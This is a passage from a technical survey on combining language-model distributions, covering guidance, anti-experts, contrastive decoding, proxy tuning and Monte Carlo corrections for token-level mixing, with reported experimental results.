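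Mixing token by token therefore weakens the guarantees for opinion pools. A token-level pool still never produces a text that any member gives zero probability, because at least one token would have a score of zero. But the partial veto can fail. In this example, the Hölder bound is 11.5% for each text that starts with A, but the token-level pool gives each one a probability of 30%.

For extrapolation, the inequality reverses. F(a) is at least 1 if p gives some probability to every text that q can produce, and it grows as the models' continuations diverge. The whole-text mixture therefore gives extra weight to tokens after which the models disagree, and token-level mixing leaves out this effect. In the earlier example with two stopping probabilities, texts from the whole-text mixture average about 15 tokens at λ = 1.9, and at λ = 2 the mixture doesn't exist. The token-level mixture exists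 for every λ, and its texts average 3.7 tokens at λ = 1.9 and 4 tokens at λ = 2.

Another small example shows how much the two versions can differ. The base model p starts with A or B equally often, while q starts with A 40% of the time. After B, the two models assign the same probabilities. After A, one ending has a probability of 1 in a million under p and one half under q.

| λ | Rare text, token by token | KL to p (nats) | Rare text, whole texts | KL to p (nats) |
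|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.5 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 31% | 4.3 | 99.999% | 14.5 |
| 5 | 12% | 1.9 | over 99.999% | 14.5 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.8 | over 99.999% | 14.5 |

For whole-text mixtures, the variance formula guarantees that the divergence from the base model never falls as λ rises. For token-level mixtures, the same is true at each token given the text so far, but the table shows that the divergence over the whole text can fall. This happens because raising λ also makes B more likely as the first token, and the models assign the same probabilities to everything that follows B. This effect doesn't reliably limit extrapolation, since the two kinds of mixture are identical when the models differ only in their probabilities for a single token, as in the three-outcome example.

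The two ways of mixing also give identical results at λ = 0 and λ = 1 for any pair of models, because F(a) is then 1 for every token. The next-token probabilities of a model trained to the optimum already reflect later rewards, and the two methods differ only when someone mixes that model with the base model.

The exact mixture can, in principle, be generated one token at a time. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a theorem that every distribution over texts can be expressed through next-token probabilities. The construction uses prefix probabilities, each of which is the total probability of all texts that begin with a given prefix. For a mixture, however, computing them requires F(a), a sum over every possible continuation.

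### Where the usual derivation fails

Sanchez and colleagues derive their guidance rule from the whole-text formula. They write the guided probability of a text as a product of guided token probabilities, and they treat this product as proportional to the prompted model's probability of the text to the power γ, divided by the unprompted model's probability to the power γ−1. The unscaled token scores do multiply to exactly that. But the rule combines logits and then applies softmax, which rescales at every token, so the probability of a text y with n tokens is actually

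p(y)^(1−λ) · q(y)^λ / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum of the scores at token t. A proportionality sign may hide a factor only if the factor is the same for every text. From the second token on, Zₜ depends on the text so far. In the squaring example, Z₂ is 1/6 after A and 1 after B, so token-level squaring makes texts that start with A six times as likely, relative to the text that starts with B, as they should be.

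Small differences in these sums build up over a long text. If they average 0.9 along one text of 100 tokens and 0.8 along another, token-level mixing raises the odds of the second text against the first by a factor of about 130,000 compared with the whole-text formula. This doesn't affect the experiments of Sanchez and colleagues, which test the token-level rule directly, but a theorem about the whole-text product may not hold for the distribution their program samples from.

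Mixing token by token and mixing whole texts give similar results when rescaling changes little. A string can often be split into tokens in several ways, but a tokenizer produces only one of them, the canonical one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) compares two ways to remove the others. The token-level method rules out non-canonical tokens at each step, and the whole-text method conditions the whole-text distribution on being canonical. Models give each non-canonical token very little probability, so the two methods give similar results. For a small model on one dataset, the token-level method lowered log-loss from 201.0 to 200.7 bits per string, and the whole-text method lowered it to 199.1. On a second dataset, the token-level method was better for all but one model. Extrapolation between two quite different models can change the probabilities far more at each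 token.

### The continuation factor as a value function

For a designed reward r, the KL-regularized optimum gives the next token a the weight

p(a) · (average of e^(r/β) over texts that the base model writes after a)

If r/β is λ times the log ratio, this average equals (q(a)/p(a))^λ · F(a), so the weight again contains the continuation factor. The optimal value function from control theory, applied to the unfinished text, is β times the logarithm of this average.

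Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding trains a separate model to predict a simpler value function V, the average reward when the base model finishes the text. It then samples each token a in proportion to p(a) · e^(V/β). The predictor can learn from the final rewards of texts that the base model wrote. It can also learn from the rule that an unfinished text's value equals its average value one token later, which allows training on texts from other sources.

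Controlled decoding averages the reward before exponentiating it, while the whole-text optimum exponentiates first. Suppose β is 0.1. After one token, the base model's continuations get a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. After another token, they always get 0.5. Both tokens have a value of 0.5, so controlled decoding multiplies each by e^5, or about 148. The correct factor for the first token is about 11,000, because the whole-text optimum later favors the continuations that get 1.

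Mudgal and colleagues state a different objective and solve it exactly, so this isn't a mistake in their method. Their objective penalizes divergence at the next token and assumes that the unmodified base model writes the rest. They note that it is more restrictive than the sequence-level objective. When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the two factors are nearly equal.

### How samplers correct the gap

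Importance weighting is the simplest correction. A program generates several complete texts with the token-level mixture and weights each by its whole-text score divided by the probability with which the program generated it. By the formula above, this weight is Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ, which the program has already computed. The program then picks one text at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In the squaring example, texts that start with B get six times the weight of the others, which raises their share from 31% to the correct 73%.

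A limited number of samples gives only an approximate result, and the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the distribution that generated the samples. In the squaring example, this divergence is 0.37 nats per choice. A text made of 20 such choices would need on the order of 1,700 samples, and one made of 50 would need more than 100 million.

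Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the waste by comparing unfinished texts, called particles:

1. The program starts M copies of the prompt with equal weights.
2. It extends each copy by one token from the token-level mixture and multiplies the copy's weight by that step's Zₜ.
3. It computes the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This is M if all weights are equal and 1 if one copy has all the weight.
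4. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, it resamples. It draws M new copies from the current ones in proportion to their weights, which duplicates heavy copies and drops light ones, and then makes the weights equal again.
5. When all the texts are complete, it returns one at random in proportion to the weights.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for powers of a single model, the token-level version is the best way to extend the copies without looking ahead, because the change in weight is then the same whichever token the program draws. In the squaring example, however, every copy has the same weight after the first token, so the correction for choosing A comes only after the second. With ten copies, there is a 2.5% chance that none starts with B, and resampling can't then bring B back.

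Azizi and colleagues used 64 particles to sample from the fourth power of a model's distribution. Particles lose weight when they pass through passages where the model is uncertain, and those left after a resampling step descended from only about 14 of the 64 on average. To keep the weights from diverging too early, they raised the power gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens.

Metropolis–Hastings, which Karan and Du used for the same target, repeatedly revises a single text. At each step, the program picks a random position in the current text and regenerates everything after it. It then computes the ratio of the new text's probability to the old text's, first under the target and then under the generating procedure. It accepts the new text with a probability equal to the first ratio divided by the second, or always if the quotient is above 1. The unknown constant Z cancels because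 it appears in both texts' target probabilities. In the squaring example, a program that regenerates the whole text accepts every move from A to B and one in six moves from B to A. In the long run, its current text starts with B 73% of the time.

Metropolis–Hastings may need very many steps to converge on a long text. Karan and Du therefore worked in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten revisions after each new block. For answers of 679 tokens, they calculated that this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The slowdown is larger, because each revision has to wait for the previous one. Azizi and colleagues measured 10 to 43 times the latency of ordinary decoding for Metropolis–Hastings and 0.8 to 3.3 times for their own method, which still does extra computation but runs its 64 particles in parallel.

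A third approach estimates the continuation factor directly. According to Azizi and colleagues, Ji and colleagues (2026) do this by sampling possible continuations after candidate tokens, and report 2.5 to 3.5 times the usual latency.

### Does a better approximation improve the answers?

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the gap matters for real models. The researchers first gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting distributions token by token. They collected 200 completions from this product and scored each one under both the token-level and the whole-text product. The token-level product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely start under both prompts, but many different endings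 can follow it, as with A in the squaring example.

As a check, they computed the probability of each completion after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores, and the second correlation is not distinguishable from zero. The difference is large, but it comes from one pair of prompts on a small model, chosen to illustrate the problem.

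The main experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4. Each ensemble combined two prompts for the same model, or two different models with the same prompt. Chan and colleagues compared four ways to combine whole-text probabilities: the minimum, the geometric mixture (which they call the product), the arithmetic mixture and the maximum. They used equal weights, ten particles, and 100 random problems from each of five tasks, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The score was the share of probability on correct answers. These are the results in percent for two prompts with Llama:

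| Task | Better prompt alone | Arithmetic mixture | Geometric mixture | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Writing JSON data | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

The Llama results are the most favorable to the geometric mixture. Across all three models and five tasks, the geometric mixture beat the better prompt in 8 of 15 cases. It beat the arithmetic mixture in 14 and tied in one. The arithmetic mixture's exact accuracy is the average of the two prompts' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the better prompt. For database queries that average is 36.9%, but the measured accuracy is 39.3%, which suggests that using ten particles can leave an error of a couple of percentage points.

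Chan and colleagues varied the number of particles and estimated how close each run came to the exact mixture, to see whether sampling closer to the target improved the answers. For the geometric mixture and the minimum, closer runs mostly gave more correct answers. Accuracy tended to rise over the first few particles and was stable beyond ten. For example, when Phi sorted words, the token-level geometric mixture scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt alone. Using ten particles raised the score to 28.5%, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. For the arithmetic mixture and the maximum, the correlations between closeness and accuracy were weak and mostly negative.

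Multiple-choice questions were the exception, where sampling the geometric mixture more accurately didn't help. The better prompt alone beat the mixture there for all three models, so there was little reason to expect a gain.

Turning off resampling changed the minimum's accuracy by less than a point, so most of the benefit came from the weights. Azizi and colleagues found a larger effect on competition mathematics, where accuracy fell by 3.6 points without resampling. The answers in that test could be up to 2,048 tokens long, which gives the weights more time to diverge.

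The correction is slow. On the JSON task with Llama, one answer took 0.33 seconds from a single prompt and 1.93 seconds from the token-level mixture, while the corrected version took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Models with different tokenizers have no common set of tokens to mix, so Chan and colleagues combined them one byte at a time, which took 76 to 155 seconds per answer with 10 particles.

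Other evidence suggests that the distortion can be useful. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied two common rules that remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-π keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of π. Programs normally rescale the remaining probabilities at each token. The paper compared this with versions that rescale only once, over whole texts, using Metropolis–Hastings to sample from them. With the Pythia models, the whole-text versions did worse in most settings. One possible reason is that, without rescaling at each token, a text loses some probability at every step where the rule removes tokens, which favors short texts and predictable passages.

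A correction that samples the whole-text mixture more closely should therefore help when that mixture represents what the user wants, as with a physicist who is also an author. But if somebody chose the token-level rule because it produced good text, there is no reason to assume that the whole-text formula it resembles would do better.

### The same gap in diffusion models

Guidance in diffusion models has a similar gap, because mixing two predictions at every step generally doesn't yield the product of the two final distributions. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, list Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) among the works suggesting that guidance only weakly approximates this product. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, study models that start from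 hidden tokens and reveal them step by step. They prove that guidance samples the product exactly when there is one token, but generally not when there are two, because it weighs the first token it reveals without the factor for the token that is still hidden. Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, found that guidance also leaves out a rescaling constant, which makes strong guidance reveal tokens too quickly. Dividing by that constant fixes the speed. For continuous data such as images, Pfrommer and colleagues derived the exact guided distribution in a case where the prompted distribution has several clusters and the unprompted one is a single cluster of the same shape and width, centered at an equal distance from all of them. Stronger guidance exaggerates what distinguishes each cluster, but it also pulls samples toward the one output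 generated from zero noise. They prove that this pull is limited, so only some variety is lost.

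## Experiments with guidance, anti-experts and contrastive decoding

Most tests of extrapolation on language models mix the logits at each token. The tests differ in where the log ratio comes from, how large the exponent is, and whether a plausibility mask limits the choice of tokens. The first experiments used models that are now old and weak, and some of their results have held up better than others.

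### Steering away from toxic text

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered GPT-2 Large with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. The expert learned from 1.4 million online comments that no rater had called toxic. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic. At each token, the method does the following:

1. It keeps the base model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9, and removes the rest.
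2. It multiplies the base model's probability for each remaining token by (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α.
3. It rescales the results and draws a token.

The main test used 10,000 harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity. The toxicity probability in the table is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the larger GPT-2 XL, and a lower value usually means more fluent text. Variety is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

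| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Anti-expert only, α = 2 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert, α = 2 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert alone barely helped, even though it was fine-tuned only on harmless comments. Most of the improvement came from amplifying the difference between the two fine-tuned models. Human raters also found the steered text as fluent as GPT-2's and less toxic, but the toxicity margin was 10 percentage points, much smaller than one would expect from the classifier's scores. Liu, Sap and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers also overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities.

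The version with only an anti-expert did worse on all three measures, probably because its ratio compares the anti-expert with the base model, which differs from it in more than toxicity. Suppose that "lol" is ten times as common in online comments as in GPT-2's training data, whether or not the comments are toxic. The expert and the anti-expert both learn this, so it cancels in their ratio. If the base model replaces the expert, the ratio for "lol" is 1/10, and α = 2 makes the word 100 times less likely. The mixture then avoids everything typical of online comments, not only insults. A good expert therefore doesn't have to generate especially good text, but it should share the anti-expert's tendencies that are unrelated to toxicity.

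The same problem appeared when the researchers steered for sentiment, using experts trained on film reviews. They chose prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. The new continuations were positive 36% of the time with a positive expert and a negative anti-expert (α = 3.2), but only 4% of the time with the anti-expert alone (α = 2). Steering away from negative reviews doesn't specifically lead to positive text, because a text can differ from a negative review in many other ways.

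Liu, Sap and colleagues varied α between −3.4 and 3.4 on prompts that GPT-2 continued positively half the time. Sentiment and perplexity changed smoothly. They chose 3.2 because larger values reduced fluency more for each further gain in sentiment. At 3.2, 94% of continuations were positive and perplexity had risen from 29 to 46. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, so the test gives little evidence about how errors build up over a page.

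### Classifier-free guidance for text

Guidance computes its log ratio from a single model, where q is the model with the prompt and p is the same model without it. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary sampling from q. Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families, mostly at γ = 1.5. To compute p, they kept only the last token of the prompt.

Sanchez and colleagues' best-known result is on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Guidance raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% scored by PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. All 15 models improved on LAMBADA, but all 15 got worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. LLaMA-7B improved on six of the nine tests and declined on three, including trivia questions, where it fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Sanchez and colleagues could not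 explain the exceptions. LAMBADA may suit guidance unusually well, because its answers depend on the whole passage and guidance amplifies whatever the passage makes more likely.

Their programming test used more values of γ. It has 164 problems, and pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. These are the results for CodeGen-350M, a small programming model, at temperature 0.2:

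| γ | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

The best gain on a single attempt is 0.8 points, which is little more than one problem. With 100 attempts, even the smallest increase in γ causes a loss, which reaches about seven problems at its largest. Many problems that the unguided model occasionally solved were never solved by the guided model. Someone who can check many attempts, for example by running tests, would do better without guidance here.

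Guidance also lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution, from 5.4 to 4.7 in a test with Falcon-7B. It changed the order of the top tokens too, which lowering the temperature would not do. In step-by-step arithmetic, a small increase in γ increased both the number of answers in a valid format and the number that were correct. At high values of γ, the format stayed valid but the reasoning got worse.

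Larger exponents worked better when the two prompts were nearly the same. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted an edited system prompt for the chatbot GPT4All, such as one asking for a sad response, with the default system prompt, using values of γ from 1 to 6. At γ = 3, people thought the guided answer followed the edited prompt better in 75% of comparisons, while its relevance to the user's question was unchanged (52%). Relevance began to fall at γ = 4. The two prompts differed in only a few words, so most tokens probably had a log ratio near zero, and tripling it changed little.

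Guidance doubles the computation, and a developer could instead use the extra computation for a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones of twice the size. The difference wasn't statistically significant on five of the nine tests, and each approach did better on two of the other four.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, write that guidance is standard for generating images but not widely adopted for large language models. They add that models that answer questions about images normally run without it because it doesn't reliably improve them. Their method uses this kind of contrast only in training, to decide which tokens should get most of the credit for a good answer. For each token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions under the original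 prompt and under that prompt with a request for a wrong answer added. This divergence varied so much between tasks, prompts and tokens that they replaced it with its rank within the text. The same variation makes it hard to choose a single γ for every token.

### Contrastive decoding and "NetMessage"

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, observed that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones. Text to which a large model assigns much higher probability than a small one should therefore have fewer of these faults. Their method scores tokens by the log ratio of the two models' probabilities and keeps the five best partial texts at each search step. One pairing used a large model with 13 billion parameters and a small one with 125 million.

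The score depends only on the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's, so a very unlikely token can score highest. In one example, the best next token is "1961", and the large model gives it a probability of 0.1. The token "NetMessage" makes no sense there, but it gets the highest score. The large model gives it a probability of 3 × 10^−9 and the small model 8 × 10^−14, a ratio of about 37,500.

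The opposite error occurs when the right token is obvious. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log ratio is only 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations.

The plausibility mask corrects both errors. It removes every token to which the large model gives less than a tenth of its top token's probability. In the first example the top token has a probability of at least 0.1, so the cutoff is at least 0.01, and the probability of "NetMessage" is more than three million times smaller. The mask keeps "1961" because the cutoff can't exceed 0.1. In the second example the cutoff is 0.099, and all the other tokens together have a probability of about 0.01, so "orn" is the only token left.

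Li, Holtzman and colleagues also ran the method without the mask, using GPT-2 XL as the large model. Perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Variety reached its maximum of 1.0, but random tokens also get a perfect score on that measure.

Averaged over news, Wikipedia and stories, people preferred contrastive decoding with the mask 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling (sampling with the top-π rule) for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. For stories by GPT-2 XL, however, they chose nucleus sampling for fluency in 49% of comparisons and contrastive decoding in 40%. Contrastive decoding also produced less varied stories, scoring 0.83 for variety compared with 0.94 for nucleus sampling.

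A later comparison was less favorable. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, tested the method against contrastive search, which needs only one model. Contrastive search picks from the model's few most likely tokens and penalizes a token whose internal representation is close to that of an earlier one. Four graders compared texts for 150 prompts:

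| Domain | Preferred contrastive search | Preferred contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| Stories | 67.0% | 32.0% |

MAUVE ranked the two methods in the opposite order in all three domains, so Su and Xu concluded that the metric doesn't accurately reflect what people prefer. Su had helped to develop contrastive search, which calls for some caution, but they took the contrastive decoding texts from the original release. Their criticism weakens the case that contrasting two models is the best way to avoid repetition, but it hardly affects the test without the mask, where the text was unusable by any measure.

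### How masks limit the distance from a trusted model

A mask limits how far the resulting distribution can be from the trusted model, however large the exponent. If every surviving token has a probability of at least m under the trusted model, then any distribution over those tokens is within log(1/m) nats of that model. In contrastive decoding, m is a tenth of the top token's probability, so if the top token has a probability of 0.5, the limit is log 20, or 3.0 nats.

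The DExperts mask has no such fixed limit. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and 5,000 others 0.0001 each. Keeping the most likely tokens up to a total of 0.9 retains the top token and 4,000 of the others. If the expert and anti-expert disagree strongly about one of those 4,000, a large α can make it almost certain, at a distance of 9.2 nats from the base model. The contrastive decoding mask would leave only the top token, at a distance of 0.69 nats. This protects against rare tokens but also removes half of the base model's probability, which reduces variety.

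Sampling programs often mask unlikely tokens after any changes to the logits. This doesn't remove "NetMessage" if the mixture already gives it a high probability. DExperts avoids this problem by masking tokens that are unlikely under the base model, before the experts have any influence.

The guidance method of Sanchez and colleagues has no mask, and at moderate exponents it may not need one. A token's guided score is q(q/p)^(γ−1), where q is its probability with the prompt and p its probability without. Suppose a nonsense token had the two probabilities of "NetMessage", with the higher one from the prompted model. Its score would be 6 × 10^−7 at γ = 1.5 and 0.0001 at γ = 2, both negligible next to a plausible token's. At γ = 3 its score would be 4.2, higher than that of any token on which the two models agree, because such a token's score equals its probability and can't exceed 1. Contrastive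 decoding drops the extra factor of q, so only the mask excludes such nonsense tokens.

These limits apply to each token separately, so the distances still add up over a text. A mask is therefore good at preventing gibberish but much weaker against a gradual change of topic or behavior. It also inherits the trusted model's faults. The DExperts mask, for example, keeps the text close to GPT-2, the model that produces the toxic continuations.

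### Carrying fine-tuning from a small model to a large one

If a developer can afford to fine-tune a small model but not a large one, the small model's log ratio can stand in for the missing training. The mixture is

large base model · (small tuned model / small base model)

This is the DExperts formula with α = 1. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derive it from the KL-regularized optimum, with the small pair's log ratio as the reward and the large model as the base. The result equals the large model's own fine-tuned version only if fine-tuning would change the odds between any two texts by the same factor at both sizes. They also compute the mixture token by token, which adds the rescaling error that all such methods share.

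Mitchell and colleagues tested the idea on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Combining a large base model with small-scale fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and the large fine-tuned models. The reverse combination, a small base model with large-scale fine-tuning, mostly improved helpfulness. They conclude that models gain knowledge mainly from pretraining, while fine-tuning at a larger scale makes them better at doing what the user asked.

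Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same formula on standard benchmarks. They steered Llama 2 70B with the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B:

| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
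| Truthfulness, free answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Steering closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, averaged over tests that included one of toxicity. This average overstates the method's benefit, because the 7B chat model alone had already closed most of the gap. Steering captured 31% of the 70B chat model's improvement over the 7B chat model in mathematics and 70% in following instructions. On open-ended answers to questions about common misconceptions, the steered model beat the 70B chat model, perhaps because direct fine-tuning had damaged some of the large model's knowledge.

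Steering worked less well for programming. With a 7B code model as the expert, the steered 13B and 70B models beat the expert in only one of four comparisons. The mixture can be rewritten as the code model's distribution multiplied by the ratio of the large base model's distribution to the small base model's. This ratio represents the effect of more general pretraining, which Liu, Han and colleagues suspect adds little to a model that has already specialized. That may explain the weaker results.

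They varied α between 0.2 and 2 on the truthfulness questions, using Llama 2 13B. Answers became steadily more truthful as α rose, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4. Informativeness probably fell after that because the chat model sometimes declines to answer, and a larger α amplifies this behavior along with the useful ones. Choosing α for truthfulness alone would therefore make the answers less informative.

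The mathematics experiments also show a drawback of masking. Liu, Han and colleagues fine-tuned the small expert on a set of worked solutions, and it learned to put four hash signs before each final answer. The steered large models did this in more than 99.7% of their answers, although the large base models had never been trained on the format. A mask based on the large model would probably have removed the hash signs as implausible. The rule that blocks "NetMessage" can thus also block a new behavior that the developer wants, because the trusted model's probabilities don't distinguish between the two.

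If the three models have different vocabularies, a program can again combine them byte by byte. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) does this with Llama 3.1 8B and a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. The steered model consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. Limited access to a model's output probabilities is harder to work around. When Liu, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, its interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so they could adjust only the letters of multiple-choice answers. Accuracy on questions about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

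### Guidance as policy improvement

Reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect amplification to improve a policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a policy's probability for each action by f^w, where f is nonnegative and never decreases as the action's advantage rises. It proves that the new policy is at least as good as the old one for any exponent w of zero or more. The main step is that the average advantage under the old policy is zero by definition, and shifting weight toward actions with higher advantages can't lower that average.

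Frans and colleagues trained one diffusion model to imitate recorded actions, both with and without a label for good actions, and mixed the two predictions with weights w and 1−w. On simulated control tasks, performance rose with w up to a point and then fell. The theorem, whose proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, does not predict this decline.

Another mismatch appeared in a set of tests where the label marked only whether the advantage was zero or higher. The factor f is then either 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power does not change it, so the exact mixture is the same for every positive w. Yet changing w still improved performance. The improvement must come from something the exact formula leaves out, either in the trained network or in the step-by-step sampling.

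In another set of tests, the label was a goal for the agent to reach, such as a place in a maze. The success rate was higher with w = 3 than with w = 1 on 17 of 24 tasks and lower on three. It rose from 4% to 30% on the largest maze for a point-shaped agent, but many of the other differences were smaller than the variation between runs. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) adapts the same mixture to policies trained with PPO.

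Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, applied the idea to models that generate one token at a time. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to write molecules as text, with or without a list of desired properties such as weight and solubility. For a new reward function, they took several sets of properties from real molecules, computed the reward of each set, and standardized the rewards to an average of zero. They then multiplied the log ratio between the model with each set and the model without any by that set's standardized reward and by γ, and added up the results.

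Because the standardized rewards average zero, the unprompted model's exponent stays at 1 and the other exponents sum to zero. Property sets with above-average rewards act as experts and the rest as anti-experts, so the method is a version of DExperts with many experts and only one network. They all share the same training and prompt format, so they are well matched in the way that helped reduce toxicity.

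The guidance method approximates the ideal adjustment, which multiplies each token's probability by the average reward that would follow it. That average is a weighted sum of probability ratios, like an arithmetic mixture, while guidance averages the logarithms of those ratios. Guidance therefore gives too little weight to tokens that are excellent for some sets of properties and poor for others.

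Peysakhovich and Berman tested 24 reward functions. Guidance matched the reward of many steps of reinforcement learning without making the molecules less varied. Reward rose somewhat between γ = 1 and γ = 2 and then stayed level up to γ = 8. Their mask may help explain this stability because it allows only the unprompted model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.95. When the ideal properties were known in advance, asking for them worked better than guidance on average, but it did worse for four reward functions whose ideal combination was rare or absent in the training data.

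### Removing knowledge of the future

When an investor tests a forecasting model on past data, its forecasts should not use information from after the forecast date. Retraining a large model on only older text is usually too expensive. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* instead fine-tunes one small model on the information to forget and another on information to keep. Its "linear" version combines the two small models with the large one as DExperts does, with the "forget" model as the anti-expert.

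The other version uses only ranks. At each step, it removes the k tokens whose probability under the "forget" model is highest relative to the "keep" model. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities under the large model. It therefore can't promote one remaining rare token over another, as extrapolation can, and its distance from the large model depends only on how much probability it removes. For example, removing tokens that hold 90% of the probability gives a distance of 2.3 nats.

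The paper tested both versions on Gemma 3 27B, with two 4-billion-parameter models as the small pair. The large model had memorized a number of company mergers. When asked to suggest a firm for a company to acquire, it named the real target significantly less often with either version, and its general knowledge scores barely changed. On a separate benchmark for forgetting news articles, even models that only count three-word sequences worked well as the small pair, although a small model of that kind had given poor results in contrastive decoding. Counting word sequences may be enough to recognize particular names and phrases, but not to imitate the typical mistakes of a larger model.

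The main weakness the paper reports is sensitivity to answer format. If the large model starts a numbered list with a company's name where the small models give high probability to a ticker symbol, the difference between the small models is mostly noise at the one token that matters. The problem is worse if only one small model gives high probability to the large model's format, because the mismatch then doesn't cancel and the mixture amplifies it. To reduce this sensitivity, the researchers trained the small models on questions and answers that the large model had written.

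## Experiments that vary the strength of a learned reward

According to the realignment theorem, a developer who has trained one policy can get the optimum for any other KL penalty by mixing that policy with its base model. This is faster than training a new policy for each penalty. To test the method, Liu and colleagues trained a policy with β = 0.1, mixed its logits with the base model's at each token, and compared the result at each λ with a policy trained at β = 0.1/λ.

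### Mixing compared with retraining

The simplest task was to summarize news articles with T5-small, a small language model. The reward was 0 for a summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. Mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards across the values of λ, and their summaries had similar length distributions.

Liu and colleagues also tested a harder task, summarizing Reddit posts with the larger model T5-Large. A second T5-Large, trained on human comparisons of summaries, supplied the reward. They set λ to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which corresponds to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. The models summarized 1,000 test posts, and PaLM 2, a much more capable model, picked the better summary from each pair.

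Mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1. Both beat the original policy at some values above 1, so β = 0.1 was too strong a penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy with DPO instead of reinforcement learning, the same β was too weak a penalty, and λ below 1 did better. The best λ therefore depends on the training run as well as β.

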